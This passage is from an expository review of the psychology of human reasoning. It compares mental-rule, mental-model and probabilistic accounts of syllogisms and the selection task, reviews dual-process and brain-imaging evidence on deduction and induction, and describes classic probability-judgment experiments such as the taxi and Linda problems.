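Both cigarette arguments are syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion about how groups overlap. Each statement uses "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". *Theories of the Syllogism* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports that 27 of the 64 possible pairs of premises have a definite valid conclusion if all the groups have members. Some syllogisms are trivially easy, while nearly everyone gets others wrong. On average across five experiments reported in *Précis of Bayesian Rationality*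 (Oaksford and Chater, 2009), 92 per cent of people correctly concluded from "no bakers are artists" and "all chemists are bakers" that no chemists are artists. Only 16 per cent concluded from "some bakers are artists" and "no chemists are bakers" that some artists are not chemists, which is equally valid.

### Rules, models and probabilities

Lance Rips and Martin Braine each proposed that the mind contains rules of inference, much like those in a logic textbook, and applies them to sentences based on their form, regardless of content. In their theories, people have a rule for modus ponens but none for modus tollens. Suppose a person knows that if it rained, the grass is wet, and sees that the grass is dry. To conclude that it did not rain, they must suppose that it did, apply modus ponens to infer that the grass is wet, notice the contradiction, and reject the supposition. They may make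 a mistake or give up at any of these extra steps.

Byrne took suppression as evidence that people have no rule for modus ponens. Defenders of mental rules reply that a rule only applies to premises the person accepts, and that mentioning the library's opening hours makes people doubt the original conditional. Cariani and Rips develop this reply by proposing that "if A then C" is true when C holds in every relevant situation in which A holds, and that the conversation determines which situations are relevant. A premise about the library staying open makes evenings when it closes early relevant. On some of those evenings she has an essay and does not study there, so the first conditional is no longer true, but modus ponens remains valid. Suppression alone therefore cannot show that people lack the rule.

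The selection task is harder for this theory to explain. If people draw inferences from the visible side of each card, choosing the 7 requires modus tollens, and choosing the 2 corresponds to affirming the consequent. Oaksford and Chater point out that people accept modus tollens more often than affirming the consequent, but choose the 2 more often than the 7.

Philip Johnson-Laird's theory has no rules of this kind. People imagine the possibilities that the premises allow and check whether the conclusion holds in all of them. Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin (2015), in *Logic, probability, and human reasoning*, add that each mental model normally represents only what is true in a possibility and leaves out what is false. For "if it rained, the grass is wet", people start with one model:

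- rain, wet grass

If they think harder, they can fill in the rest:

- rain, wet grass
- no rain, dry grass
- no rain, wet grass

A person can draw the modus ponens conclusion directly from the initial model. That model does not include dry grass, so modus tollens requires the fuller set of models, which takes up more working memory (the information a person can keep in mind at once).

According to the theory, syllogisms that need more models are harder. Someone who hears that some Greeks are men and some men are athletes may imagine a man who is both Greek and an athlete, and conclude that some Greeks are athletes. A second model, in which the Greek men and the athletic men are different people, shows that this does not follow. In Oaksford and Chater's averages, 75 to 92 per cent of people correctly solved the valid syllogisms that need one model, compared with 56 to 69 per cent for two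 models and 16 to 66 per cent for three. The theory attributes belief bias to people searching harder for a counterexample when a conclusion looks absurd. This fits the invalid arguments well, but it does not explain why students so often rejected valid conclusions that they disbelieved, since those have no counterexamples. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird add that people may be more cautious about accepting unbelievable conclusions.

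Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, and separately Jonathan Evans and David Over, argue that people treat most of these problems as problems about uncertainty. On their account, a person's credence in "if A then C" equals their credence in C given A. Psychologists call this the Equation. To find that credence, the person supposes that A is true, adjusts their other beliefs to fit, and sees how likely C now seems. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test, after Frank Ramsey. On this account, modus ponens is a form of Bayesian updating. If someone's credence that the grass is wet given that it rained is 0.9, then when they learn that it rained, their credence that the grass is wet becomes 0.9.

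Suppression is then unsurprising, because the library's opening hours remind people of a reason why the student might not study there, which lowers the probability of studying given an essay. Belief bias also looks different if premises can be uncertain. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that theories which allow this uncertainty do not need the traditional contrast between logic and belief. For instance, by Adams's bound, a person who gives a credence of 0.05 to the conclusion "some cigarettes are not addictive" cannot coherently be confident of both premises. This is a good reason to doubt the premises in everyday life, but Evans, Barston and Pollard told students to assume that they were true. Doubting the premises also does not justify accepting the invalid arguments. Students who accepted those seem to have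 been judging whether the conclusion was true rather than whether it followed.

The basic probabilistic model predicts modus tollens poorly. In the lawn example, the probability of no rain given dry grass is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, compared with 0.9 for modus ponens, so modus tollens should seem more convincing. In experiments, people find it less convincing. In the model, modus tollens is weaker only when the probabilities of A and C add up to more than 1, and even with the best-fitting probabilities the predicted gap is too small. Oaksford and Chater respond that hearing a premise can change a person's belief in the conditional. If somebody mentions that a car did not start, the listener assumes that the driver turned the key, and so trusts "if you turn the key, the car starts" less. This explanation is plausible and improves the fit, but it gives the model more freedom to match whatever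 people do.

For syllogisms, Oaksford and Chater propose rules of thumb that approximate probabilistic reasoning. They treat a statement as more informative the more surprising it would be if it were true of two groups picked at random. "All" is the most informative, followed by "most", "few", "some", "no" and "some are not". The main rule is to give the conclusion the same form as the less informative premise. This yields the correct "no chemists are artists" in the easy example. In the hard one it suggests "no" again, but the right answer is "some are not". The rules also apply to "most" and "few". For example, given an "all" premise and a "most" premise, as many as 85 per cent of participants drew the "most" conclusion that the account predicts.

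Apart from these rules of thumb, Oaksford and Chater's theory describes what problem people solve rather than how they solve it, so in principle someone could solve a probabilistic problem by building mental models. The theories still conflict because they disagree about what "if" means and which answers are mistakes.

### Choosing the most informative card

The probabilistic account's most ambitious claim is that the usual "mistake" on the selection task is a sensible choice. Oaksford and Chater suggest that people treat the cards as a sample and ask whether the two properties generally go together. In their example, the rule is that swans are white, and each card shows on one side whether a bird is a swan and on the other whether it is white.

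Suppose that 20 per cent of birds are swans and 30 per cent are white. A person gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the dependence hypothesis, 90 per cent of swans are white. On the independence hypothesis, swans are white no more often than other birds, so 30 per cent of them are. The person wants to turn over the cards that will reduce this uncertainty most. Uncertainty has a standard measure in bits, where p is the credence in dependence:

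H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. The calculation for the swan card follows.

1. If the other side says "white", Bayes' rule raises credence in dependence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits.
2. If it says "not white", credence falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125, and 0.54 bits remain.
3. The person expects "white" with a probability of 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3, and "not white" with a probability of 0.4.
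4. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54 ≈ 0.70 bits, so the card is worth about 0.30 bits.

The same calculation for the other cards gives these values.

| Card | What might be on the back | Probability under dependence | Probability under independence | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swan (like the A) | White | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| White (like the 2) | Swan | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
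| Not white (like the 7) | Swan | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Not swan (like the K) | White | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The ranking matches the cards people choose. Finding a swan behind "not white" would be very informative, but it would happen only about 11 per cent of the time, and finding any other bird there would provide almost no information. The result depends on the properties being rare. If 70 per cent of birds were white and the other numbers stayed the same, the "not white" card would provide about 0.03 bits and the "white" card only 0.003.

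In one version of the task, participants could pick several cards of the 2 type and several of the 7 type. They chose more of the 7 type when the experimenters made the property in the second half of the rule common, as the information model predicts. In 2001 the psychologist Hiroshi Yama tested the model against the idea that people just pick the cards mentioned in the rule. Yama used a rule ending in "not Rhesus positive" and told people that Rhesus-negative blood was rare. People matching the words would choose the Rhesus-positive card, but the rare Rhesus-negative card is more informative. Their choices mostly agreed with the information model. Some other experiments found no effect of probability. Oaksford and Chater attributed these failures to weak manipulations, and found the effect with the same materials after letting participants see how common each kind of card was.

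The model fits standard results best when the two properties have probabilities of 0.22 and 0.27. Oaksford and Chater chose those numbers to fit the data, so the fit is weaker evidence for the model than the experiments that vary rarity. But other researchers have found independent support for the assumption that people expect the properties in a hypothesis to be rare.

A more basic objection is that Wason asked about four particular cards, so turning over the 2 is useless, however rare 2s are elsewhere. If Oaksford and Chater are right, people are sensibly answering a different question, perhaps because everyday hypotheses are rarely about four objects. Even so, most people fail to answer the question they were asked.

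Rules of conduct need another explanation, since an under-age drinker breaks the rule about beer but does not make it false. Oaksford and Chater assume that people value catching offenders and regard every other check as wasted effort. Only the beer and under-age cards can reveal an offender, so only they are worth turning over.

Ragni and colleagues raise a different problem, that people do not choose each card separately. In one experiment with 351 participants, the selections had an uncertainty of 2.8 bits. The researchers then simulated the experiment 10,000 times, picking each card independently at the rate people had picked it. The simulations averaged 3.13 bits, and none was as low as 2.8. People evidently choose cards in combinations, which rules out theories that treat each choice as independent. Ragni and colleagues set Oaksford and Chater's model aside because it doesn't predict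 how often people choose each combination, but that makes the model incomplete rather than false.

Johnson-Laird and his coauthors compared the two theories they thought precise enough, and a model that he and Wason had published in 1970 fitted better. In this model, people with no insight choose only cards the rule mentions, people with partial insight consider every card and may add the 7, and people with full insight choose only cards that could break the rule. The comparison is limited because Johnson-Laird helped to write both the winning model and the analysis, the model has three adjustable numbers, and the analysis tested only a cut-down version of the competing theory.

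### Where the theories predict different answers

Mental-model theory predicts some mistakes that neither good rules nor good probabilities would produce. Johnson-Laird and colleagues describe a problem with two assertions:

- Either the pie is on the table or else the cake is.
- Either the pie is not on the table or else the cake is.

Most people say that both assertions could be true. For each assertion, they imagine the cake on the table as one possibility, so the two seem compatible. But "either … or else" means that exactly one part is true. If the cake is on the table, the first assertion requires the pie to be absent, and the second requires it to be present. If there is no cake, the first requires the pie and the second rules it out. So the assertions cannot both be true. People make this mistake because they keep track of what is true in each possibility but forget what must be false.

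Someone who reads "or else" as allowing both parts to be true would be right to answer yes, so the result depends on how people understand the phrase. Participants do well on similar control problems where leaving out what is false still leads to the right answer. That supports the mental-model theory, which predicted such errors from its account of how people represent possibilities.

Evidence about counterexamples is more mixed. People use them without prompting, most often to reject a conclusion that is compatible with the premises but does not follow from them. Mental-model theorists originally claimed that people routinely search for counterexamples, but Khemlani and Johnson-Laird now accept that they don't. Oaksford and Chater cite a 1999 study in which participants wrote down or drew the alternatives they considered. The number they produced was unrelated to the number of models that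 a syllogism requires according to mental-model theory.

The theories also disagree about the word "if". Johnson-Laird and colleagues report experiments that compared sentences such as "if the wine is Italian then it is red" with "if the wine is Italian then it is probably red". Participants judged whether each sentence meant that all the wines were red or that a large proportion were. Their answers differed greatly between the two sentences, which Johnson-Laird and colleagues think should not happen if a plain "if" is already probabilistic. This counts against the view that the two sentences mean the same. It is weaker evidence against the Equation, since a speaker might use the plain sentence when the probability of red given Italian is close to 1 and add "probably" when it is lower.

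A more direct test is to ask people how probable a conditional is. In the lawn example, rain with wet grass has a probability of 0.18 and rain with dry grass 0.02. By the Equation, "if it rained, the grass is wet" has a probability of 0.18/0.20, or 0.9. In elementary logic, "if A then C" is false only when A is true and C is false, so the probability would be 1 − 0.02, or 0.98. A person who thought only of the initial mental model might say 0.18.

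Oaksford and Chater cite two studies from 2003 that supported the Equation. Johnson-Laird and colleagues cite others that did not, including one in which only a minority of well-educated participants gave answers consistent with it, and only for some kinds of conditional. The Equation may describe the way many people understand many conditionals, but the evidence does not support it as a general law.

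The elementary-logic reading fits people's judgments less well, because it makes "it did not rain, so if it rained, the grass stayed dry" a valid argument, and people usually reject arguments of this kind. The Equation explains why they do. With the lawn numbers, the premise has a probability of 0.8 and the conclusion only 0.1. Mental-model theorists also reject the argument, because they hold that "if A then C" implies that A and C could happen together, which the premise does not establish.

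Johnson-Laird and colleagues extend the same idea to "or". The inference from "Viv visited Ireland or Scotland, but not both" to "Viv visited Ireland or Scotland, or both" is valid both in classical logic and probabilistically. But they think that people who reject it are reasoning correctly, because the premise does not establish that Viv could have visited both. A simpler possible explanation is that people object to the conclusion because someone who knew that Viv had visited only one country would mislead listeners by adding "or both". They may still recognise that the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true.

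Markovits, Brisson and de Chantal (2015), in *Deductive Updating Is Not Bayesian*, compared counterexamples and probabilities in one experiment. They gave participants a rule of the form "if P then Q" about something on a newly discovered planet, and told them that Q was true. Some participants judged whether P followed logically, and others judged how likely P was. Everyone then learned the results of 1,000 observations in which Q was true. P was also true in 50 of these observations in one version of the experiment and in 950 in the other.

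When P was true in only 50 cases, people rated the conclusion as less likely and were less willing to say that it followed. When P was true in 950 cases, ratings of likelihood stayed high, as Bayes' rule would suggest, but people were still less willing to say that the conclusion followed. Fifty cases of Q without P are enough to refute a claim of validity, even though P remains very probable. A second study found the same pattern for denying the antecedent.

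This is good evidence that people asked whether a conclusion follows don't just report how likely they think it is. The paper's title fairly describes the judgements of validity, but the likelihood ratings changed roughly as a Bayesian's should. A Bayesian could reply that judging validity means judging whether P is certain given Q, and that the observations showed it was not. Even then, the main point would stand that people can apply a stricter standard than high probability when a question calls for one.

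Syllogisms allow the broadest comparison of theories, because there are only 64 possible pairs of premises, few enough to test them all. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found twelve published theories, a number they call "a small disaster", and compared seven of them with data from six studies. Each pair of premises has nine possible responses: eight conclusions and "nothing follows". For each response, a theory scored a point if it correctly predicted whether people would reliably give that response.

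Khemlani and Johnson-Laird judged none of the theories adequate. They are mental-model theorists themselves, but they concluded that their own theory's shortcomings ruled it out as the correct account of these problems. Johnson-Laird and colleagues later described the accuracy of the probabilistic rules of thumb as middling. Their comparison included mReasoner, a newer mental-model program of their own, which scored highest. Members of the same group had already collected the data, so mReasoner's score is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new results would be.

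The scoring is also generous, because a theory gets a point for each response it correctly doesn't predict. If people reliably give two of the nine responses to some pair, a theory that predicts no responses still gets seven points out of nine, so a score of 80 per cent is much weaker evidence than it seems. The scoring ignores how many people give each response, so a theory can do well without explaining why 92 per cent of people reach one valid conclusion and only 16 per cent reach another.

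### The dispute over a "new paradigm"

Supporters of the probabilistic account often call it the "new paradigm" in the psychology of reasoning. Oaksford and Chater (2020), in *New paradigms in the psychology of reasoning*, say that it arose over the previous 25 years and that it explains why people stray from logic and why some arguments that logicians call fallacies are rationally persuasive. They also apply it to inductive problems, which deductive logic barely covers.

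In 2022 the psychologists Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda objected to the name "new paradigm". They argued that nobody had defined it precisely enough to tell what belongs to it, that there had never been a single old paradigm for it to replace, and that the field had developed more continuously than talk of a revolution suggests. Johnson-Laird and colleagues' comparison of five groups of probabilistic theorists gives some support to the charge of vagueness. All five groups accept the Equation, one of them with reservations, but only two hold that people rely on probabilistic validity instead of logical validity. Johnson-Laird and colleagues oppose the approach, but the disagreements they list are about specific claims that anyone can check.

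Oaksford replied that the movement clearly exists across the cognitive and brain sciences, even if the word "paradigm" is open to question. He also denied that mental models are better at explaining the steps of reasoning, since other methods, such as sampling, could carry out Bayesian reasoning. In his view, the newer versions of mental-model theory lack an account of what problem people are solving. In his reply, Over criticised "massive modalization", the practice in those newer versions of reading ordinary statements with "if" and "or" as claims about what is possible, as in the example of Viv's travels. Oaksford saw common ground in the idea that people simulate small parts of the world, and in the importance of argument between people as well as individual reasoning.

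*Human Reasoning* (Over and Evans, 2024), a more recent statement of the probabilistic view, says that ordinary reasoning mostly goes from degrees of belief, or from suppositions that matter for some purpose, to probable conclusions. Over and Evans object that researchers traditionally asked people to reason from arbitrary assumptions and took classical logic as the only standard. They also distinguish fast, intuitive thinking, which people share with other animals, from slow, reflective thinking, which is more characteristic of humans. Johnson-Laird and colleagues similarly distinguish quickly building an initial mental model from deliberately filling in the rest. Both groups therefore allow that a person may answer a problem differently after thinking longer.

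## Tests of whether deduction and induction are separate mental processes

Mental-model theory and the probabilistic account are different accounts of how people reason, but each explains both deduction and induction with one kind of process. Dual-process theorists propose two, similar to Over and Evans's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, reflective thinking. Heit considers it plausible that people rely more on the fast process for induction and more on the slow one for deduction, although the two processes do not correspond exactly to induction and deduction.

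Most older experiments could not test whether deduction and induction are separate processes, because researchers studied each with a different sort of problem. If people respond differently to syllogisms than to questions about whether wolves have hearts, the difference may come from the problems themselves. A better method is to give two groups the same arguments and ask one group whether the conclusion must be true and the other whether it is plausible.

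According to the simplest one-process theory, which psychologists call the criterion-shift account, people judge both plausibility and validity on a single scale of argument strength, from worthless to completely compelling. They accept an argument as plausible if it exceeds a moderate threshold, and as valid only if it exceeds a much higher one.

### The same arguments, two questions

Rips (2001), in *Two Kinds of Reasoning*, tested arguments in which validity and plausibility conflict. One argument has the premise that Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean, and the conclusion that she rolls in the mud. It is valid, although the premise is odd. Another has the premise that Jill rolls in the mud, and the conclusion that she rolls in the mud and gets dirty. It is invalid, although the conclusion is plausible. People who judged validity accepted more arguments of the first type, while people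 who judged strength accepted more of the second. Moving a threshold along a single scale of argument strength cannot produce this reversal, because the stronger type would be accepted more often wherever the threshold was. Rips concluded that people have distinct ways to evaluate arguments.

Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, pointed out a gap in this reasoning. People who judge plausibility probably draw on their knowledge that rolling in mud makes people dirty, which in effect adds a premise. With that premise, the "gets dirty" argument is strong. Both groups might therefore apply the same scale to different information.

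To prevent this, Heit and Rotello replaced the events with letters, as in "Jill does D and Jill does R, therefore Jill does D". In their first experiment, 40 students judged whether eight such arguments were valid and another 40 judged whether they were strong. The second experiment had 48 students in each group and used arguments about categories. For example, "All birds have property C, therefore all robins have property C" is valid, but the reverse argument, from robins to birds, is not.

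| Experiment | Question | Valid arguments accepted (%) | Invalid arguments accepted (%) | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Valid? | 89 | 22 | 1.68 |
| Letters | Strong? | 93 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Categories | Valid? | 92 | 24 | 1.69 |
| Categories | Strong? | 88 | 57 | 0.78 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Suppose that the strength people see in valid arguments varies around some average in a bell-shaped curve, and that invalid arguments have a similar curve with a lower average. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. In the letters experiment, an acceptance rate of 89 per cent puts the average valid argument 1.23 standard deviations above the validity threshold, and a rate of 22 per cent puts the average invalid argument 0.77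 below it. The distance is 2.00. For the strength question, the same calculation gives 1.35. (The figures in the table are lower because Heit and Rotello calculated d′ for each student and then averaged.)

If the threshold alone had moved, the distance would have stayed the same. With a threshold low enough to accept 55 per cent of the invalid arguments, students should have accepted about 98 per cent of the valid ones, but they accepted 93 per cent. In the categories experiment, they accepted slightly fewer valid arguments when judging strength, although a lower threshold should have led them to accept more. Heit and Rotello concluded that a shift in threshold could not explain the results. But the evidence rests on a few percentage points near the top of the scale, where careless answers matter a good deal. They also thought it too early to rule out one-process theories.

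The categories experiment also gave slight evidence that the two tasks have something in common. Students were a little more willing to accept arguments about typical members of a category, such as robins, than about atypical ones, such as penguins, although typicality should not affect logical validity. This effect did not differ reliably between the two groups.

### A one-scale explanation

In *How many kinds of reasoning?*, Lassiter and Goodman (2012) proposed that people judge whether a conclusion is "plausible" or "necessary" differently because the words have different meanings. In their model, the strength of an argument is the probability of its conclusion given its premises, raised to a power that depends on the word. A probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever the power, so the choice of word makes little difference to very strong arguments but a large difference to middling ones.

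They tested this on 507 people by varying one word in arguments about unfamiliar biological facts. For example, cows and seals have some enzyme, so it is plausible (or necessary, likely, certain and so on) that horses have it. People accepted 94 per cent of valid arguments with "plausible" and 82 per cent with "necessary". For invalid arguments, the rates were 82 and 41 per cent. The d′ was 0.63 for "plausible" and 1.15 for "necessary", so changing one word was enough to produce the pattern that Heit and Rotello had found.

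The best-fitting powers, relative to the same arguments with no such word, were 0.24 for "plausible" and 1.38 for "necessary". Leaving aside random answers, if 60 per cent of people accept the plain argument, the model predicts that 88 per cent will accept it with "plausible" and 49 per cent with "necessary". If 90 per cent accept the plain argument, the predictions are 97 and 86 per cent. The model's predictions were about as accurate as using one half of the data to predict the other, so little except noise was left to explain.

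These results prove that a single scale can produce different values of d′, but not that people use one. Agreeing that "it is necessary that horses have enzyme X" is also not quite the same as judging that a conclusion follows, since someone might accept the argument and still deny that horses need the enzyme. Rips's crossing also remains unexplained. Lassiter and Goodman did not find it and note that Heit and Rotello had not either, but arguments about letters and enzymes are a poor test because they do not set validity against common knowledge about causes.

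### Why a difference does not prove two processes

Suppose a teacher gives pupils an easy and a hard arithmetic test, before and after a week of practice. The average mark rises from 94 to 97 per cent on the easy test and from 40 to 60 per cent on the hard one. The larger gain on the hard test does not show that the tests measure separate abilities. Marks on the easy test had almost no room to rise, so the same improvement in arithmetic raised them less. The case for two abilities would be much stronger if one teaching method led to higher marks on the easy test and another led to higher marks on the hard test.

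Psychologists often infer two processes when they find that something affects one task more than another, according to Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*. This inference tacitly assumes that equal changes in the mind produce equal changes in the answers. They recommend state-trace analysis instead, which assumes only that a stronger argument never gets a lower acceptance rate than a weaker one. Under that assumption, if a single quantity determines the answers, the conditions of an experiment must have the same order of acceptance rates on both tasks. A reliable reversal of that order between tasks, like the crossing that Rips reported, is evidence for more than one quantity.

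For example, in 2005 Evans and Curtis-Holmes found that people who had to judge syllogisms quickly paid less attention to validity and more to whether the conclusion was believable. This could reflect a fast process taking over from a slow one, but a single scale is enough to explain the acceptance rates, because the four kinds of syllogism (valid or invalid, believable or unbelievable) ranked in nearly the same order with and without time pressure.

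Stephens and colleagues ran 16 tests of this sort on data from nine papers that prominent dual-process theorists had cited in support of their view. In three cases they knew the standard deviation of people's answers, and none of those needed a second quantity. In the other 13 they had to assume a standard deviation. Six of the 13 showed a reliable reversal at 0.10, but none did at 0.20 or 0.30. Similar experiments have typically had standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.25, so 0.10 is optimistic. However, a single quantity is the method's default unless the data contradict it, and a small or noisy experiment may miss a real reversal.

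Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, turned one-process and two-process theories into a large set of models, some with one scale and some with two. They compared the models with an earlier experiment, a database of studies in which people judged both validity and strength, and a new experiment of their own. Their method, signed difference analysis, is based on which acceptance rates rise and fall together, so it does not depend on bell-shaped curves as d′ does. They rejected almost every model they could test, including all those with two scales. The only model not rejected in any of the three comparisons had a single scale of strength and two thresholds, one for validity and one for plausibility, that can move independently.

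Stephens and colleagues report in a supplement that, in their new experiment, validity affected the answers to the two questions by reliably different amounts for one class of arguments. Researchers had often taken such a result as a sign of two processes, but the one-scale model fits it. However, these methods can reject only testable two-process models. A two-process model with enough freedom can fit any data, so they cannot reject it, but its fit is also little evidence in its favor.

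Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, came closer to Rips's original test by varying both validity and believability. Their three experiments also examined the effects of a simultaneous memory task, people's memory capacity, and the time available. Many of the differences that dual-process theorists expect appeared. Validity mattered more when people judged whether the conclusion was necessarily true, and believability mattered more when they judged whether it was plausible. People with less memory capacity were less sensitive to validity. But in each experiment, state-trace analysis found that one dimension was enough to account for the results. This weakens Rips's case, because varying believability could have produced a crossing large enough to require a second dimension, but did not.

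A single scale of argument strength also fits the experiment by Markovits and colleagues in which people learned that P was true in 950 of 1,000 cases of Q. If the 50 exceptions lower an argument's strength to about 0.95, the argument could fall below the threshold for "follows logically" but still count as very likely.

A single scale of strength could still result from several processes. People might build mental models, estimate probabilities and apply rules, then combine the results into one impression of strength, and researchers who saw only the final judgments could not tell how people had reached them. The surviving model does make it less likely that people use one measure of strength for induction and an independent one for deduction.

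### Brain scans of deduction and induction

Brain activity might separate the two processes even if people's answers cannot. In studies by Goel and colleagues (1997) and Osherson and colleagues (1998), half of the participants judged whether arguments were valid and the other half judged whether the same arguments were plausible. Heit reports that both studies linked the two tasks to distinct brain areas. In 2001, Parsons and Osherson reported a system for deduction in the right half of the brain and one for probabilistic reasoning in the left. In *Differential involvement of left prefrontal cortex in inductive and deductive reasoning* (2004), Goel and Dolan reported a separation between the two kinds of reasoning within the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

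The review *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* notes that all four studies found somewhat different brain activity for deduction and induction, and that all except Goel and Dolan's used identical materials for both. It treats such differences as support for dual-process theories if the tasks are otherwise equal. Otherwise equal tasks are hard to guarantee, even with identical arguments. Someone who applies a stricter threshold may check the argument more carefully or take longer, which could change brain activity without changing the kind of reasoning.

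Researchers also disagree about where in the brain deduction happens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, combined data from 38 articles because individual studies had given inconsistent results. They found regions mainly in the left half of the brain, whereas Parsons and Osherson had reported mainly the right. A more recent paper, *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, again places deduction on the right. Some of this disagreement may come from differences between tasks, but it makes any one map of deduction hard to trust.

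One possible reason is that the area that handles a function such as language may be in a slightly different place in each person, so averaging across people can blur neighbouring functions together. *Deductive and Inductive Processing Dissociate in the Human Brain* (Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared tasks within each of 16 participants, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. For induction, participants saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and tried to work out the rule. In a control task, they knew the rule and only had to apply it. For deduction, the study compared modus tollens with the easier modus ponens.

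Finding the rule by induction activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult mental work. Harder deductions activated other areas more than easier ones did, including two in the left frontal lobe that responded only weakly to induction, but they did not increase activity in the multiple demand network.

However, these tasks differ in more than the type of inference. One uses lists of digits and the other uses sentences with "if", a difference that the studies with identical arguments avoided. The induction task also requires people to think of a rule and test it, which is partly abduction. And comparing two deductions cancels out whatever both need equally, so it cannot show that the multiple demand network plays no part in deduction.

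Another finding makes a clean separation less likely. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* describes a group of frontal areas, distinct from the multiple demand network, that respond strongly during both deduction and induction. They also respond when people multiply and divide. Deduction and induction may therefore use some of the same areas and some different ones, rather than relying on a single reasoning system or two separate ones.

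### Whether logic uses the language areas

If people reason by applying rules to sentences, the brain's language areas might carry out that reasoning. There was some evidence for this. According to *Seeing inferences*, activity in a part of the left frontal lobe also involved in language predicts when people grasp the logical structure of premises. But the same paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from an overlap in location.

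Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is ...*, located the language areas in each of 29 adults by comparing responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. Between 17 and 23 of the adults then did each reasoning task. The language areas responded strongly to the written deductions, as they would to any sentences, but no more strongly to modus tollens than to modus ponens. Working out a rule for numbers raised activity in these areas slightly, by about a sixth as much as reading sentences did.

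Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, or loss of language, caused by extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Both had great difficulty with grammar and could not reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, and neither result was reliably different from those of healthy people of similar age. On a test of completing visual patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages.

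One clear case would show that an adult can do these tasks with very little grammar, so two patients are enough. The evidence is weaker for deduction, because the patients could not read the "if" problems and the visual patterns require induction as well as deduction. The results also don't show whether children need language to learn to reason. If the result extends to pure deduction, it counts against theories in which people reason in English or another natural language. It would not rule out Rips's mental rules, which could operate on abstract symbols, or mental models, which don't require sentences.

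Even if later studies always find separate brain areas for deduction and induction, people might use the same method for both. The left and right visual areas process opposite halves of what a person sees, but in much the same way. One area could also carry out several procedures. Scans can show that brain damage might impair one ability and spare another, but they do not show the steps by which people reason.

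## Experiments on judging probabilities

The most direct way to test whether people's credences match Bayes' rule is to give them all the numbers needed to apply it and ask for the posterior. The psychologist Ward Edwards did this in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. One bag contains 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and another contains the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The experimenter then asks how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

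A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, and the reverse holds for a blue chip. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving four red chips. The odds in favour of the mostly red bag are therefore (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.97. Most people answer between 0.7 and 0.8. Edwards called this conservatism: people revise their credence in the right direction but not far enough.

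In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported what looks like the opposite mistake. In their taxi problem, 85 per cent of a city's taxis are green and 15 per cent are blue. A taxi hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was blue. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. If 100 taxis drove past, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones. So the probability that the taxi was blue is 12/29, or about 0.41. Many people say 0.80, which is the witness's accuracy. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, because people ignore the prior (the "base rate" of blue taxis).

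People don't always ignore the base rate. In another version, the two companies are the same size but green taxis cause 85 per cent of the accidents. The correct answer is still 0.41, but the median answer fell to about 0.60. People evidently pay more attention to a base rate when they can see why it matters to the accident. Some of the original answers may be defensible, because a company's share of the taxis may differ from its share of night-time accidents, which would justify a different prior. But 0.80 is correct only for someone who thought blue and green were equally likely before hearing the witness.

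### The conjunction fallacy

In their best-known problem, which requires no arithmetic, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second option. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable. Choosing it is called the conjunction fallacy, which curi used as evidence for Popper's account of thinking.

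Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to representativeness, the rule of thumb of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Linda fits the stereotype of a feminist bank teller better than that of a bank teller. Others suspect that participants understood the question differently, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist.

That explanation doesn't account for the results of a second experiment. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. All the "-ing" words have "n" in that position, so the second number must be at least as large. But the median estimates were 13.4 for the "-ing" words and 4.7 for the words with "n" as the sixth letter. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of,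 and people seem to have judged how common the words were by how easily they came to mind.

### Natural frequencies

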